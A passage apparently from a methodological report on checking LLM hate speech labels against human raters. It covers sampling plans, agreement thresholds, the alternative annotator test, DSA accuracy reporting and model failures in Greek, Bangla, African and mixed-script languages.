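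Singh and colleagues used the open model Qwen3-VL to name groups of posts that Bluesky had labelled. Three people rated the names of 31 groups on a five-point scale, using ten sample posts from each group. The average was 4.58, and 92.5% of the 93 ratings were 4 or 5. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.686, so the raters largely agreed on which names were weaker. But ten posts are weak evidence for a whole group. If a fifth of a group's posts were about something its name did not cover, a random sample of ten would contain none of them about 11% of the time.

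Hansen proposes a check that needs no human raters. A model writes new texts from the label alone, and software measures how closely these resemble the original text. Hansen warns that this may fail for hate speech, because a model that recognises it may still refuse to write it.

### A sampling plan for 10,000 terms

Suppose that a model has filtered 6,000 English and 4,000 French candidates, keeping 2,000 and 1,500 of them. The team wants to know how accurate the filter is in each language. It could draw four random samples, one for each combination of language and verdict. The table shows what it would learn if 10% of the kept terms and 5% of the rejected ones turned out to be wrong:

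| | Terms | Terms to check | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate | Wrong decisions in the full list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English, kept | 2,000 | 300 | 30 | 7.1% to 13.9% | 140 to 280 |
| English, rejected | 4,000 | 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 130 to 300 |
| French, kept | 1,500 | 300 | 30 | 7.1% to 13.9% | 110 to 210 |
| French, rejected | 2,500 | 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% | 80 to 190 |

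The samples of rejected terms are larger because errors there are rarer and each error found represents more terms in the full set. In English, about 1,800 of the kept terms would be correct and about 200 derogatory terms would have been wrongly rejected, so recall would be about 90%. The uncertainty about the rejected terms alone would put recall between 86% and 93%.

The team would shuffle the 1,400 terms within each language and give them to two raters who know that language well. The raters would work separately, with the dictionary definitions but without the model's verdicts. A third person would decide the terms on which they differed, but the team would calculate agreement from the two raters' original judgments, before anyone saw the model's verdicts. At a minute per term for each rater, the ratings would take about 47 hours in total.

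For the kept terms, the raters would also choose categories before seeing the model's. The team would then add terms from small categories until it had checked at least 50 in each, or all of them if there were fewer. Fifty terms with 90% correct labels give an interval of 79% to 96%, which is narrow enough to spot a category with many wrong labels but too wide to rank the categories by accuracy. The added terms would need lower weights in any overall figure, because the team would have deliberately oversampled them.

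Finally, reviewers would check every claim in 100 descriptions per language, recording false statements, missing senses and poor writing separately. If 90 of the 100 had no serious fault, the 95% confidence interval for that share would be 83% to 94%.

A team that could make only about 560 checks, roughly the number of English and French entries that the two legal experts reviewed, could take 140 terms from each of the four groups. If the error rates were the same, the team could estimate that 84% to 94% of the kept terms in each language were correct, and that the model had wrongly rejected between about 100 and 400 English terms. The second range is wide, but the team couldn't estimate the number of wrongly rejected terms at all by checking only kept terms.

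## How much agreement is enough to replace human raters

A team can use a well-drawn sample to estimate how often its model and its human raters agree, and to calculate how precise that estimate is. The team must then decide whether the agreement is high enough for the model to replace the raters. Many researchers borrow a threshold for this, such as 80% raw agreement or a kappa of 0.61. Most of these thresholds are conventions that researchers devised to check whether people label consistently, not whether a model can replace them.

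### The usual thresholds

Researchers who label interviews, news articles or behaviour by hand have long treated 80% raw agreement as acceptable and 90% as good. These thresholds are conventions with no calculation behind them, and they are very easy to meet when violations are rare, because raw agreement is high almost regardless of how well the model finds violations.

The most common scale for kappa comes from a 1977 article by two statisticians, Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

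| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them to help discuss one example, in which neurologists had diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Later researchers treated "substantial" agreement as a minimum standard.

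Krippendorff recommends relying on labels only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80. He and his colleagues adopted these levels in the 1960s for a study of violence on television. He argues that labels reveal little about the texts if they depend heavily on who assigned them, and that the required reliability should rise with the harm a wrong conclusion could do. These are reasons to demand high reliability, but they don't justify 0.80 over, say, 0.75. Artstein and Poesio support 0.80 because only values above it gave labels of reasonable quality in their own projects, though they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose.

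For a rare label, kappa is roughly the chance that a second rater would confirm a flag. At a kappa of 0.80, the second rater would fail to confirm about one flag in five, and at 0.667, about one in three. A team can judge whether those rates are acceptable.

The same labels can also pass under one convention and fail under another. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election. Pairs of workers agreed on whether a post was satire 92% of the time, which passes the 90% threshold, but their average kappa was 0.16, which counts as "slight" agreement. For hate speech, raw agreement was 91% and alpha was 0.18.

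These human hate speech labels would have fallen below even Krippendorff's lower threshold of 0.667. The native speakers who labelled tweets for Tonneau and colleagues had higher agreement, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, but would also have fallen short. If people can't reach 0.667 with one another, a model that doesn't reach it with them isn't necessarily a worse rater than they are.

A threshold for removing a post can be set by comparing the harms of the two possible errors. Suppose that wrongly removing a harmless post does harm W and leaving a violation up does harm M. Removing a post is then the better choice if its probability of being a violation is greater than W / (W + M). If a wrong removal is twice as bad as a missed violation, the probability must exceed 67%. If missing a threat of violence is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, the probability need only exceed 10%. People will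 disagree about the sizes of these harms, but the formula makes their assumptions explicit.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

European law requires platforms to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation but sets no minimum. Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of that moderation, along with its purposes and any safeguards, but does not say how to calculate accuracy. Most small companies are exempt. Others must report at least once a year, and the very largest platforms every six months, with their accuracy indicators broken down by official EU language.

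A high accuracy figure can mean very little without a definition of accuracy. For example, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate on the tweets Tonneau and colleagues studied. A platform might instead count an error only when a user appeals successfully, which leaves out every missed violation and every mistaken flag that the user did not appeal.

In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy argues that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) mostly collects counts of platforms' actions, when outsiders need to know how often those actions were right. He calls the accuracy information published so far essentially meaningless. For example, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled within a quarter in late 2024, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. This suggests that at least some of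 the increase came from wrongful removals, but nobody outside Meta can calculate precision from these figures, because willingness to appeal varies between people and groups.

Platforms could publish better figures. Davy, a former data scientist on Canva's trust and safety team, says companies already use precision and recall internally. In 2019, a group of experts Facebook had commissioned urged it to publish both, and more than six years later it still had not.

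*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced common templates for the reports from July 2025, with a section for indicators of accuracy. According to Davy, it standardised the format without defining the metrics. The European Commission says the templates make it easy to compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. Comparing the quality of those decisions is much harder if each platform can define accuracy for itself. Davy is more hopeful about the Act's other provisions, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks their services pose and give approved researchers access to data.

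### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace the fixed threshold with a comparison between the model and individual people. They argue that a model can stand in for a rater if it matches the other raters about as well as that person does, after allowing for the money and effort it saves. The test needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 randomly chosen items:

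1. Leave one rater out.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
3. Count the items on which the model has the higher share, the rater has the higher share, or the two are tied.
4. Test whether the rater's lead over the model is smaller than a margin, epsilon (ε), which represents the savings from using a model.
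5. Repeat this for every rater, and apply a stricter standard of significance because there are several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters against whom the model succeeded. The model passes if this is at least 0.5.

The statistic in step 4 is

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

where n is the number of items and d is the share of items on which the rater did better minus the share on which the model did better. Each item counts as 1 if the rater did better, −1 if the model did better and 0 for a tie, and s is the standard deviation of these values. A sufficiently negative t counts as a win for the model.

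For example, if the model does worse than one rater on 16 of 100 items, better on 20 and equally well on 64, then d is 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04, s is about 0.60, and s / √n is about 0.06. With ε at 0.1, t is −0.14 / 0.06, or about −2.3. If the rater's true lead were 0.1, a value this low would occur about 1.1% of the time, so the model wins at the usual 5% level. With ε at 0, t is only about −0.7 and the model does not win. The model did slightly better than the rater, but 100 items are too few to establish that it is truly better.

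With the correction in step 5, whether the model beats one rater also depends on its results against the others. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of wins that are false. With three raters, a single win requires a probability of about 0.9% or less, so the 1.1% in the example would not be enough by itself. But if the probability for a second rater is also below about 1.8%, the model beats both and passes with a winning rate of two thirds.

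### What the margin allows

Calderon and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.1 when the human raters are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators such as students, and 0.2 for experts, because replacing experts saves the most. An awkward consequence is that the test is most lenient towards the model when the people it would replace are the best qualified.

With enough items, a model can also pass while being worse than the raters. Suppose a rater does better than the model on 24% of items and worse on 20%. With 100 items and an ε of 0.1, t is about −0.9 and the model does not win. With 1,000 items and the same percentages, t is about −2.9 and the model wins. This is appropriate if the savings justify a small loss of quality, but passing then means the model was not much worse than a person.

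The result depends largely on the choice of margin, ε. In Calderon and colleagues' analysis, almost every model failed with an ε below 0.05 and almost every model passed with one above 0.3. They used this pattern to help choose their recommended values, so the margin is still a convention, as is the required winning rate of 0.5. They accept any value that a researcher can justify, including by the consequences of mistakes. The justification is more convincing if the researcher chooses the value before seeing the labels.

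### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, none of them a moderation task. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were strong at the time but are now several generations old. The table shows how many models passed when given instructions but no examples. Two could not process images, so only four attempted the image tasks.

| Task | Human raters | ε | Models that passed |
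|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| Star ratings from restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |
| How two words are related | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| Framing of climate articles | Trained annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
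| Features of skin lesions | Trained annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | Experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Better of two chatbot conversations | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |

Adding four labelled examples to the prompt let two models pass the test on summaries, so at least one model passed on nine of the ten datasets. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered performance in many cases.

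The pass rates reflect how the models compared with the raters more than how accurate the models were. GPT-4o passed on word relations despite matching the majority label only 38% of the time, because pairs of crowd workers agreed only 33% of the time. It failed on the chatbot conversations, where it matched the majority 68% of the time. A pass therefore does not mean that the labels are good enough to use, since the human raters may themselves have been too inconsistent for the purpose.

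Results also varied within a task. In the skin lesion task, all four models passed when asked about colour but struggled when asked about shape. This is a reason to test each moderation policy separately.

### Rare violations and single experts

In its basic form, the test has the same weakness as raw agreement when one label dominates. Suppose four people label 100 posts and the model never flags any. The left-out rater flags six, and a majority of the other three agrees with four of those flags and disagrees with two. The model therefore does worse than the left-out rater on four posts, better on two and ties on the other 94. With an ε of 0.1, t is about −3.3, so the model easily beats the rater in the test despite never flagging a post.

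Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and offer a correction that gives each label equal total weight. If the majority of the other three raters flagged five posts, each of those posts counts 19 times as much as one of the 95 harmless ones. The rater's lead rises from 0.02 to about 0.39, far above the margin, and the model loses the comparison. Anyone who applies the test to hate speech in ordinary posts needs this correction.

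The two legal experts who reviewed the vocabularies that Claude filtered saw Claude's answers, so their review could not serve as such a test. Calderon and colleagues describe a variant for a team with only one expert. The expert labels a sample, several lay people label the same items, and the team compares how often the model and each lay person match the expert. This would suit a vocabulary well if the expert labels it without seeing the model's answers. However, a team can easily abuse the variant by recruiting careless lay raters, which will make its model look good.

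### Testing for equivalence

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead check whether replacing a person with a model changes how well the group agrees. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of human raters, then recalculate it with the model in place of each rater in turn. To measure uncertainty, they repeat this on hundreds of random resamples of the items.

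An ordinary significance test could not show that the swap makes no difference, because a small sample can hide a real difference. He et al. therefore use two one-sided tests, one to rule out that alpha falls by more than a set margin and the other to rule out that it rises by more than that margin. They base the margin on the difference in alpha between two separate groups of people labelling the same items, so it reflects how much human groups already vary.

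They tried this with GPT-4o mini on 100 films that people had rated and 100 political statements whose truthfulness people had judged:

| | Film ratings | Truth of statements |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, model replacing one person | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Alpha, random labels replacing one person | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger of the two p-values for the model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
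| Result for the model | Equivalent | Not shown to be equivalent |

He et al. conclude that models are better suited to matters of taste than to fact-checking, but the figures support this only weakly. On the political statements, replacing a person with the model barely changed alpha, and random labels came closer to passing than the model did, with a larger p-value of 0.092. The margin's standard deviation across runs was also almost as large as its average, so in some runs the margin probably allowed almost no difference.

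The groups were also large, with 19 people for films and 43 for political statements. Replacing one of 43 people hardly affects alpha, whatever labels the replacement gives. The formula also uses the number of resamples as its sample size, so a researcher can make the p-values smaller by drawing more resamples, without collecting any more labels.

Taking the margin from human variation is still a good idea, because it bases choices like ε on data. But equivalence is an odd goal for moderation. A model that agreed with the human raters much better than they agreed with one another would raise alpha and could fail the test. The human raters' own alpha was below 0.2 on both of these datasets, so a model could pass on either one without agreeing closely with them.

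### When raters disagree for good reason

The comparisons so far treat disagreement among people as noise around a right answer. Some of it is noise, since raters get tired and misread posts. But different experiences can also lead two attentive people to disagree about whether a joke demeans women, and then it is less clear what a model should match.

One possible target is the average opinion of a group. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models and people to estimate what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group, using 120 comments. The expected squared error of an average of k estimates is

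bias² + cV + (1 − c)V / k

where V is the variance of a single estimate and c is the correlation between the estimators' errors. Averaging more estimates shrinks only the last term. It does nothing about a bias that all the estimators share.

Suppose that 70% of women find a comment toxic. A randomly chosen woman's own yes-or-no answer is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of this percentage, with an expected squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging five women's answers cuts this to 0.042, which is still a typical error of about 20 percentage points. A model that consistently answered 55% would be off by only 15 points.

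Amin and colleagues found that one model estimate of women's opinion was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. Many hate speech datasets take their reference label from three people. On this evidence, a model's estimate can sometimes be closer to a group's opinion than the reference label researchers use to score it. The models also predicted the group's opinion better than individual people did, including people who belonged to the group.

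The advantage has limits. In a separate dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, the tested model's error grew as the group became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Letting models reason at length sometimes made their estimates worse, apparently because they began applying a definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. Because a model's answers vary little, it can repeat the same wrong estimate of a small group's opinion indefinitely.

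An accurate agreement percentage also does not settle what the label should be. If 30% of a targeted group find a post hateful, a majority vote records it as harmless, and scoring against that vote penalises a model that labels the post hateful. The alternative annotator test has the same bias. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for category labels, the best possible model under their scoring always predicts the majority label. They note that in hate speech annotation, a single dissenting rater from an underrepresented group is often the one who spots the offence, and they suggest giving more weight to such raters or to posts that only one person flagged. This protects minority views, but somebody has to decide which views should get the extra weight.

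### Differences that agreement does not reveal

Even when a model ranks posts much as people do, it may use the labels differently. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, compared nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with the human raters behind Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of about 50,000 comments. Raters answer ten questions about each comment, from whether it is respectful to whether it calls for genocide. The analysis uses a Rasch model, a statistical method that separates the comment from the question and the rater:

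log(odds of choosing an answer over the next milder one) = hatefulness of comment − difficulty of question − severity of rater − threshold for that answer

A rater's "severity" is how hateful a comment must be before the rater calls it hateful, so a rater with low severity flags readily. All nine models had lower severity than the median human rater. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily. The nine models were more cautious than expected about giving high ratings for dehumanisation, violence and genocide, but applied the overall label "hate speech" more broadly. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models read questions about such extreme content more literally than people do.

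All nine models also flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity would predict, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. A single agreement figure would average out these differences.

On the violence question, alpha among the models was 0.758, high enough for tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. But the models' answers did not form a good five-point scale. Each step up to a more extreme answer should require a more violent comment, and the estimated thresholds were out of order. Human raters' answers to this question did not form a good scale either, and the collection's creators had already merged the five answers into two for that reason. Agreement can therefore be high even when a question is badly designed, and a severity cut-off chosen from human ratings may not suit a model's ratings.

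In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) count how often a model gives a label that no human rater chose, which they call a ghost prediction. Unlike majority scoring, this measure distinguishes answers that match a dissenting rater from answers that match no rater at all. But it depends on how many people labelled each item. With 32 raters, somebody will have chosen almost every answer, whereas with five or six, many answers remain unused. On a rating scale, an answer of 3 also counts as a ghost prediction when the raters are split between 2 and 4, even though it is the average of their ratings.

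Lai and colleagues also compared the models' ghost predictions with the behaviour of different groups of raters. They profiled the models on three of their four datasets and found them least similar to men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa and most similar to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. About 22% of these men were in the quarter of raters most similar to the model, compared with about 29% of the women. The men were already the largest group of raters, so recruiting more of them would not have closed the gap.

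This result is more a warning than a finding to rely on, because the four models were small and old and only one dataset had enough information about its raters for the comparison. When Lai and colleagues profiled the models on that dataset, the pattern changed from model to model, and one model was more similar than average to the young African men. The results from the other datasets were almost identical for every model. Lai and colleagues attribute this similarity to biases in shared training data, but it may also mean that their method, which reduces each rater and model to three numbers, captures little about any particular model.

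### Models that agree with one another

Asking several models and accepting the answer they share may look like a way around unreliable human raters. Wang and colleagues tried it on 97,696 election posts from X, using two models each from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They compared the models with one another and, on the 1,000 posts that crowd workers had labelled, with the majority vote of three workers. The table gives Cohen's kappa:

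| Label | Between pairs of models (average) | Between pairs of workers (average) | Between each model and the workers' majority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conspiracy | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Speculation | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the workers' majority. On the Landis and Koch scale, their agreement with one another about hate speech was "substantial", but their agreement with the workers was only "fair" or "moderate". Wang and colleagues take the high agreement among models as a sign of their potential as reliable support tools. It shows that the models label consistently, but models can agree perfectly and still miss many hateful posts. If two models both miss the same 30 of 100 hateful posts and make no other mistakes, each has a recall of 70%.

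Models may make the same mistakes because they learn from overlapping text and, in Wang and colleagues' study, received the same prompt. Combining their votes tests whether they do. If three models were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time, and a vote of five about 94%. In the study, votes of three models had an average kappa of 0.43 with the workers on hate speech, while GPT-4o alone had 0.46. Votes of five did slightly worse than votes of three. This suggests that the models largely shared their disagreements with the workers, so adding more votes could not remove them.

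The workers' majority is also an uncertain standard. Only 34 people took part, 16 of them liberal and six conservative. Those further to the right were somewhat more likely to call a post hate speech, so a different mix of workers would have produced different reference labels. Because each person labelled dozens of posts, the roughly 3,000 labels are weaker statistical evidence for these political differences than the same number of independent labels would be. Wang and colleagues also justify checking only 1% of their posts by citing simulations in which this was enough if reliability was above 0.7. Their workers' reliability was well below that on most labels.

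The low agreement with people could therefore reflect errors by the models, errors by the workers or real differences of opinion. Agreement among the models doesn't show which of these is the cause, so people still need to do a blind check of a random sample of the posts the models agree on.

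## Where labels fail by language

Good agreement in one language is weak evidence about another. Liartis and colleagues tested their finished system on 600 English, 400 French and 600 Greek tweets. Eighteen people from organisations that work on hate speech, digital rights and online safety labelled them, three to a tweet. The table compares Claude's verdicts with the majority labels:

| | English | French | Greek |
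|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Recall | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Krippendorff's alpha among the raters | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Tweets with at least one "yes" and one "no" | 29% | 10% | 22% |
| Tweets that are hateful by majority label | 50% | 54% | 38% |

Claude found about nine in ten hateful tweets in every language, but it over-flagged in Greek. One in four of the Greek tweets it flagged was not hateful, compared with about one in 12 in English and one in 25 in French.

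Disagreement among the raters does not explain the lower precision in Greek, because the English raters disagreed more than the Greek ones. The gap also remains on the tweets where all three raters gave the same definite answer. On those tweets, precision was 0.76 in Greek and 0.97 in each of the other two languages.

Precision was lower in Greek partly because a smaller share of the Greek tweets were violations. The published figures imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 19% of harmless tweets in Greek, 8% in English and 4% in French. With the same error rates on an evenly split Greek set, precision would have been about 0.83, so the smaller share of violations accounts for roughly half of the precision gap with English. The Greek tweets also came from a collection of offensive language, so the harmless ones probably included more insults that target no group, which are easy to mistake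 for hate speech.

But Llama-Krikri, a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model adapted to Greek, had a precision of 0.82 and an F1 of 0.84 on the same tweets, slightly above Claude's. Claude beat comparable small models by 0.08 in English and 0.12 in French. This suggests that Claude's weaker Greek was part of the problem.

The vocabulary review could not have revealed this weakness because people, not Claude, filtered the Greek terms. The figure of over 90% for Claude's filtering covers only English and French, where Claude also did well on tweets. If Claude had filtered the Greek list and over-flagged in the same way, it would have kept many words that didn't belong.

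### Seventeen models on Bangla

Bangla has more than 200 million speakers but relatively little labelled data. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026) collected 5,000 comments from X, Facebook and YouTube, half of them hateful. Three graduate students each gave every comment one of six labels: offensive, sexual harassment, violence, harmful, propaganda or not hateful. The majority vote became the reference label.

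Seventeen models then labelled the comments from instructions in Bangla. The prompt also gave the model an identity, such as a woman, a Muslim or a journalist, to see whether this changed its labels. Here are six of the models. The first two columns of figures are for the "female" identity, and the last is the mismatch between the labels given as "female" and as "not female":

| Model | Cohen's kappa | F1 | Mismatch |
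|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.44 | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.43 | 3% |
| o1 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.41 | 21% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.24 | 0.29 | 22% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1% |

Size was a poor guide to quality, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama nearly matched one almost nine times as large. Stability was a poor guide too, since Mistral hardly ever changed its labels with the identity, yet they agreed with the human labels only a little more than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo's reasons scored 0.94 for similarity to the human raters' reasons, but that did not mean its labels were good.

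The contrast between a kappa of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.44 probably means that the better models could tell hateful comments from harmless ones but confused the kinds of hate. For example, a comment urging people to beat a man with shoes is labelled as violence but is also offensive. Scores rose when Hasan and colleagues used fewer labels, and rose most when they removed "offensive". Some of the difficulty therefore comes from overlapping categories, which would cause problems in any language.

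Hasan and colleagues conclude that no model was a "human-like" annotator, but they required a kappa and an F1 of at least 0.85, which is very demanding for hate speech. The people who labelled the English, French and Greek tweets had alphas of 0.54 to 0.74. The study had no English comparison, so it cannot show how much the use of Bangla lowered the models' scores. Some scores differ between its text and its tables, and the figures here are from the tables. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

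### Fifteen African languages

In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neither. GPT-4o, given no examples, had F1 scores ranging from 0.46 in Tigrinya to 0.75 in Yoruba. Low agreement among the raters could explain the Tigrinya score, but not the score of only 0.54 in Zulu, where the raters were among the most consistent.

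The study also trained AfroXLMR-76L, a small model that had already learned from text in all 15 languages, on the labelled tweets. It did better overall, with an average F1 of 0.78 compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o with 20 examples in the prompt. For the hateful label alone, the results varied much more:

| F1 for hateful tweets | GPT-4o, 20 examples | AfroXLMR-76L |
|---|---:|---:|
| Xhosa | 0.38 | 0.72 |
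| Hausa | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Tigrinya | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Algerian Arabic | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Yoruba | 0.53 | 0.12 |

GPT-4o did better than the small model on hateful tweets in five of the 15 languages. In Yoruba, the small model was trained on fewer than 200 hateful tweets and missed or mislabelled nearly all of those in the test. A team choosing a model by its average score would not have seen this failure.

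A model can also look safe because it did not understand the text. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to six models, and native speakers found that most of the models understood Yoruba poorly.

### Mixed languages and other scripts

Many people write Hindi in Latin letters or switch languages mid-sentence. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems on HateCheck and Multilingual HateCheck, public collections of test sentences that native speakers wrote or checked. The sentences cover 11 languages, and the Hindi ones use Latin script. The systems had to distinguish hate without slurs or profanity from harmless sentences that resemble hate.

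The table shows how often a model ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). The models are two sizes of Qwen3Guard, an open safety model. The last column gives the average of native speakers' accuracy on hateful sentences and their accuracy on harmless ones. This average is on a scale comparable to the models' scores.

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | Native speakers |
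|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine other languages, average | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger model was much better than the smaller one in nine languages but hardly better in the two where the smaller one was weakest. It missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi. It also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language. A platform that counted only wrongful flags would conclude that the model worked best for Hindi speakers, when it made few such flags because it handled Hindi poorly.

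Another model, PolyGuard, made both kinds of error in Arabic, one of the 17 languages its developers trained it to moderate. It wrongly flagged 69% of harmless Arabic sentences, its highest rate in any language. It also missed 16% of the hateful ones, compared with at most 6% in every other language except Hindi.

These results may not carry over fully to real posts. The sentences are artificial, and the hateful ones come from only about 20 templates per language. Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are designed to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts. Sabadin and colleagues run or advise a company that develops the kind of moderation software they argue for in their paper.

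Converting text into its usual script does not reliably fix labelling errors. In *X-MuTeST*, Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026) used software to convert YouTube comments in mixed Telugu and English from Latin to Telugu script. GPT-4o labelled 65% of them correctly, compared with 78% of English tweets. They blame errors in the conversion, but GPT-4o labelled only 55% of Hindi tweets correctly, and those had not been converted. About two thirds of the Hindi tweets were harmless, so a program that never flagged anything would have scored about 66%.

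### Why the gaps arise

A language model learns what a word means from the sentences in which it appears. If a slur appears in few of them, the model has to infer its meaning from the surrounding words or from similar terms in languages better covered in its training. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models in eight Southeast Asian languages, and the open model Pangea had the lowest F1 in Tagalog, at 0.54. Pangea's original multilingual training had left out Tagalog, and further training that included 5,000 labelled Tagalog posts raised the score to 0.68. But an earlier version of the AfriHate team's best model, which had not learned from Tigrinya or Twi text before it was trained on the labelled tweets, then did about as well in both languages as the version that had.

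Developers often fill gaps in their data by translating English material, and translation can lose the insult. Rehman and colleagues translate one Hindi comment as "Whoever feels offended, let them comment, dogs are allowed to bark." Three models identified "dogs" as the insulting word but missed the Hindi expressions for taking offence and barking, which are also very offensive. The English version sounds more like a mild taunt, so a model that saw only the translation would have even less evidence that the comment is offensive.

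Translation can also change tone. For *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond to factual errors, a lead annotator labelled replies in English translation, and native speakers then checked the labels against the original replies and sometimes changed them. These changes suggest that machine translation had altered how strongly a reply seemed to agree or object.

Even a fluent reader may not know what a word means in a particular region. The Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Muhammad and colleagues collected Hausa tweets using supposedly hateful keywords and found that most were harmless, partly because of such regional differences. In Greek, "αδελφή" can mean a sister, a nun or, as a slur, a gay man. The rest of the sentence often shows which Greek meaning the writer intended, but a short tweet containing "aboki"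 may not show which region the writer is from, and training a model on more text would not add that information.

The policy may also fit one country better than another. Local experts for *SEAHateCheck* drew up lists of protected groups from each country's laws. The Thai list includes vulnerable workers, whom Meta's definition of hateful conduct does not cover. *AfriHate* counts attacks over political affiliation as hate, which Meta's policy does not. About three quarters of its hateful Tigrinya tweets had a political target, so a model that applied Meta's policy perfectly would label many of them harmless and appear bad at Tigrinya.

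This mismatch probably was not the main reason for GPT-4o's low Tigrinya score. Its prompts used broader definitions, including the United Nations one. Almost nine in ten hateful Kinyarwanda tweets were also political, but GPT-4o labelled those well.

### What each remedy achieved

Writing the prompt in the language of the posts takes little effort, but Liartis and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between prompts in the target language and prompts in English. They tested only their own system and three European languages.

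Labelled examples helped more. In *AfriHate*, putting five examples in the prompt raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 0.63 to 0.69, and 20 raised it to 0.72. The gain was 0.17 in Zulu but about 0.01 in Hausa, so a team would have to check that examples help in each language. Weaker models gained the most. Gemma 2 27B's F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.57 with five examples.

A local vocabulary helped Claude find more hateful tweets but did not stop it over-flagging. The table compares Claude judging tweets by itself with the full system, which also looks up terms in the vocabulary:

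| | Recall without vocabulary | Recall with vocabulary | Precision without | Precision with |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Greek | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

The system flags a tweet if either part does, so the vocabulary can only add flags. Requiring both parts to agree would remove many false alarms, but it would also limit recall on hateful Greek tweets to at most 30%, the share the vocabulary caught by itself.

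None of these studies measured whether translating posts into English first improves a model's labels. Translation lost insults and altered tone in the examples, which is a reason to test it on a sample before relying on it, with native speakers labelling the originals.

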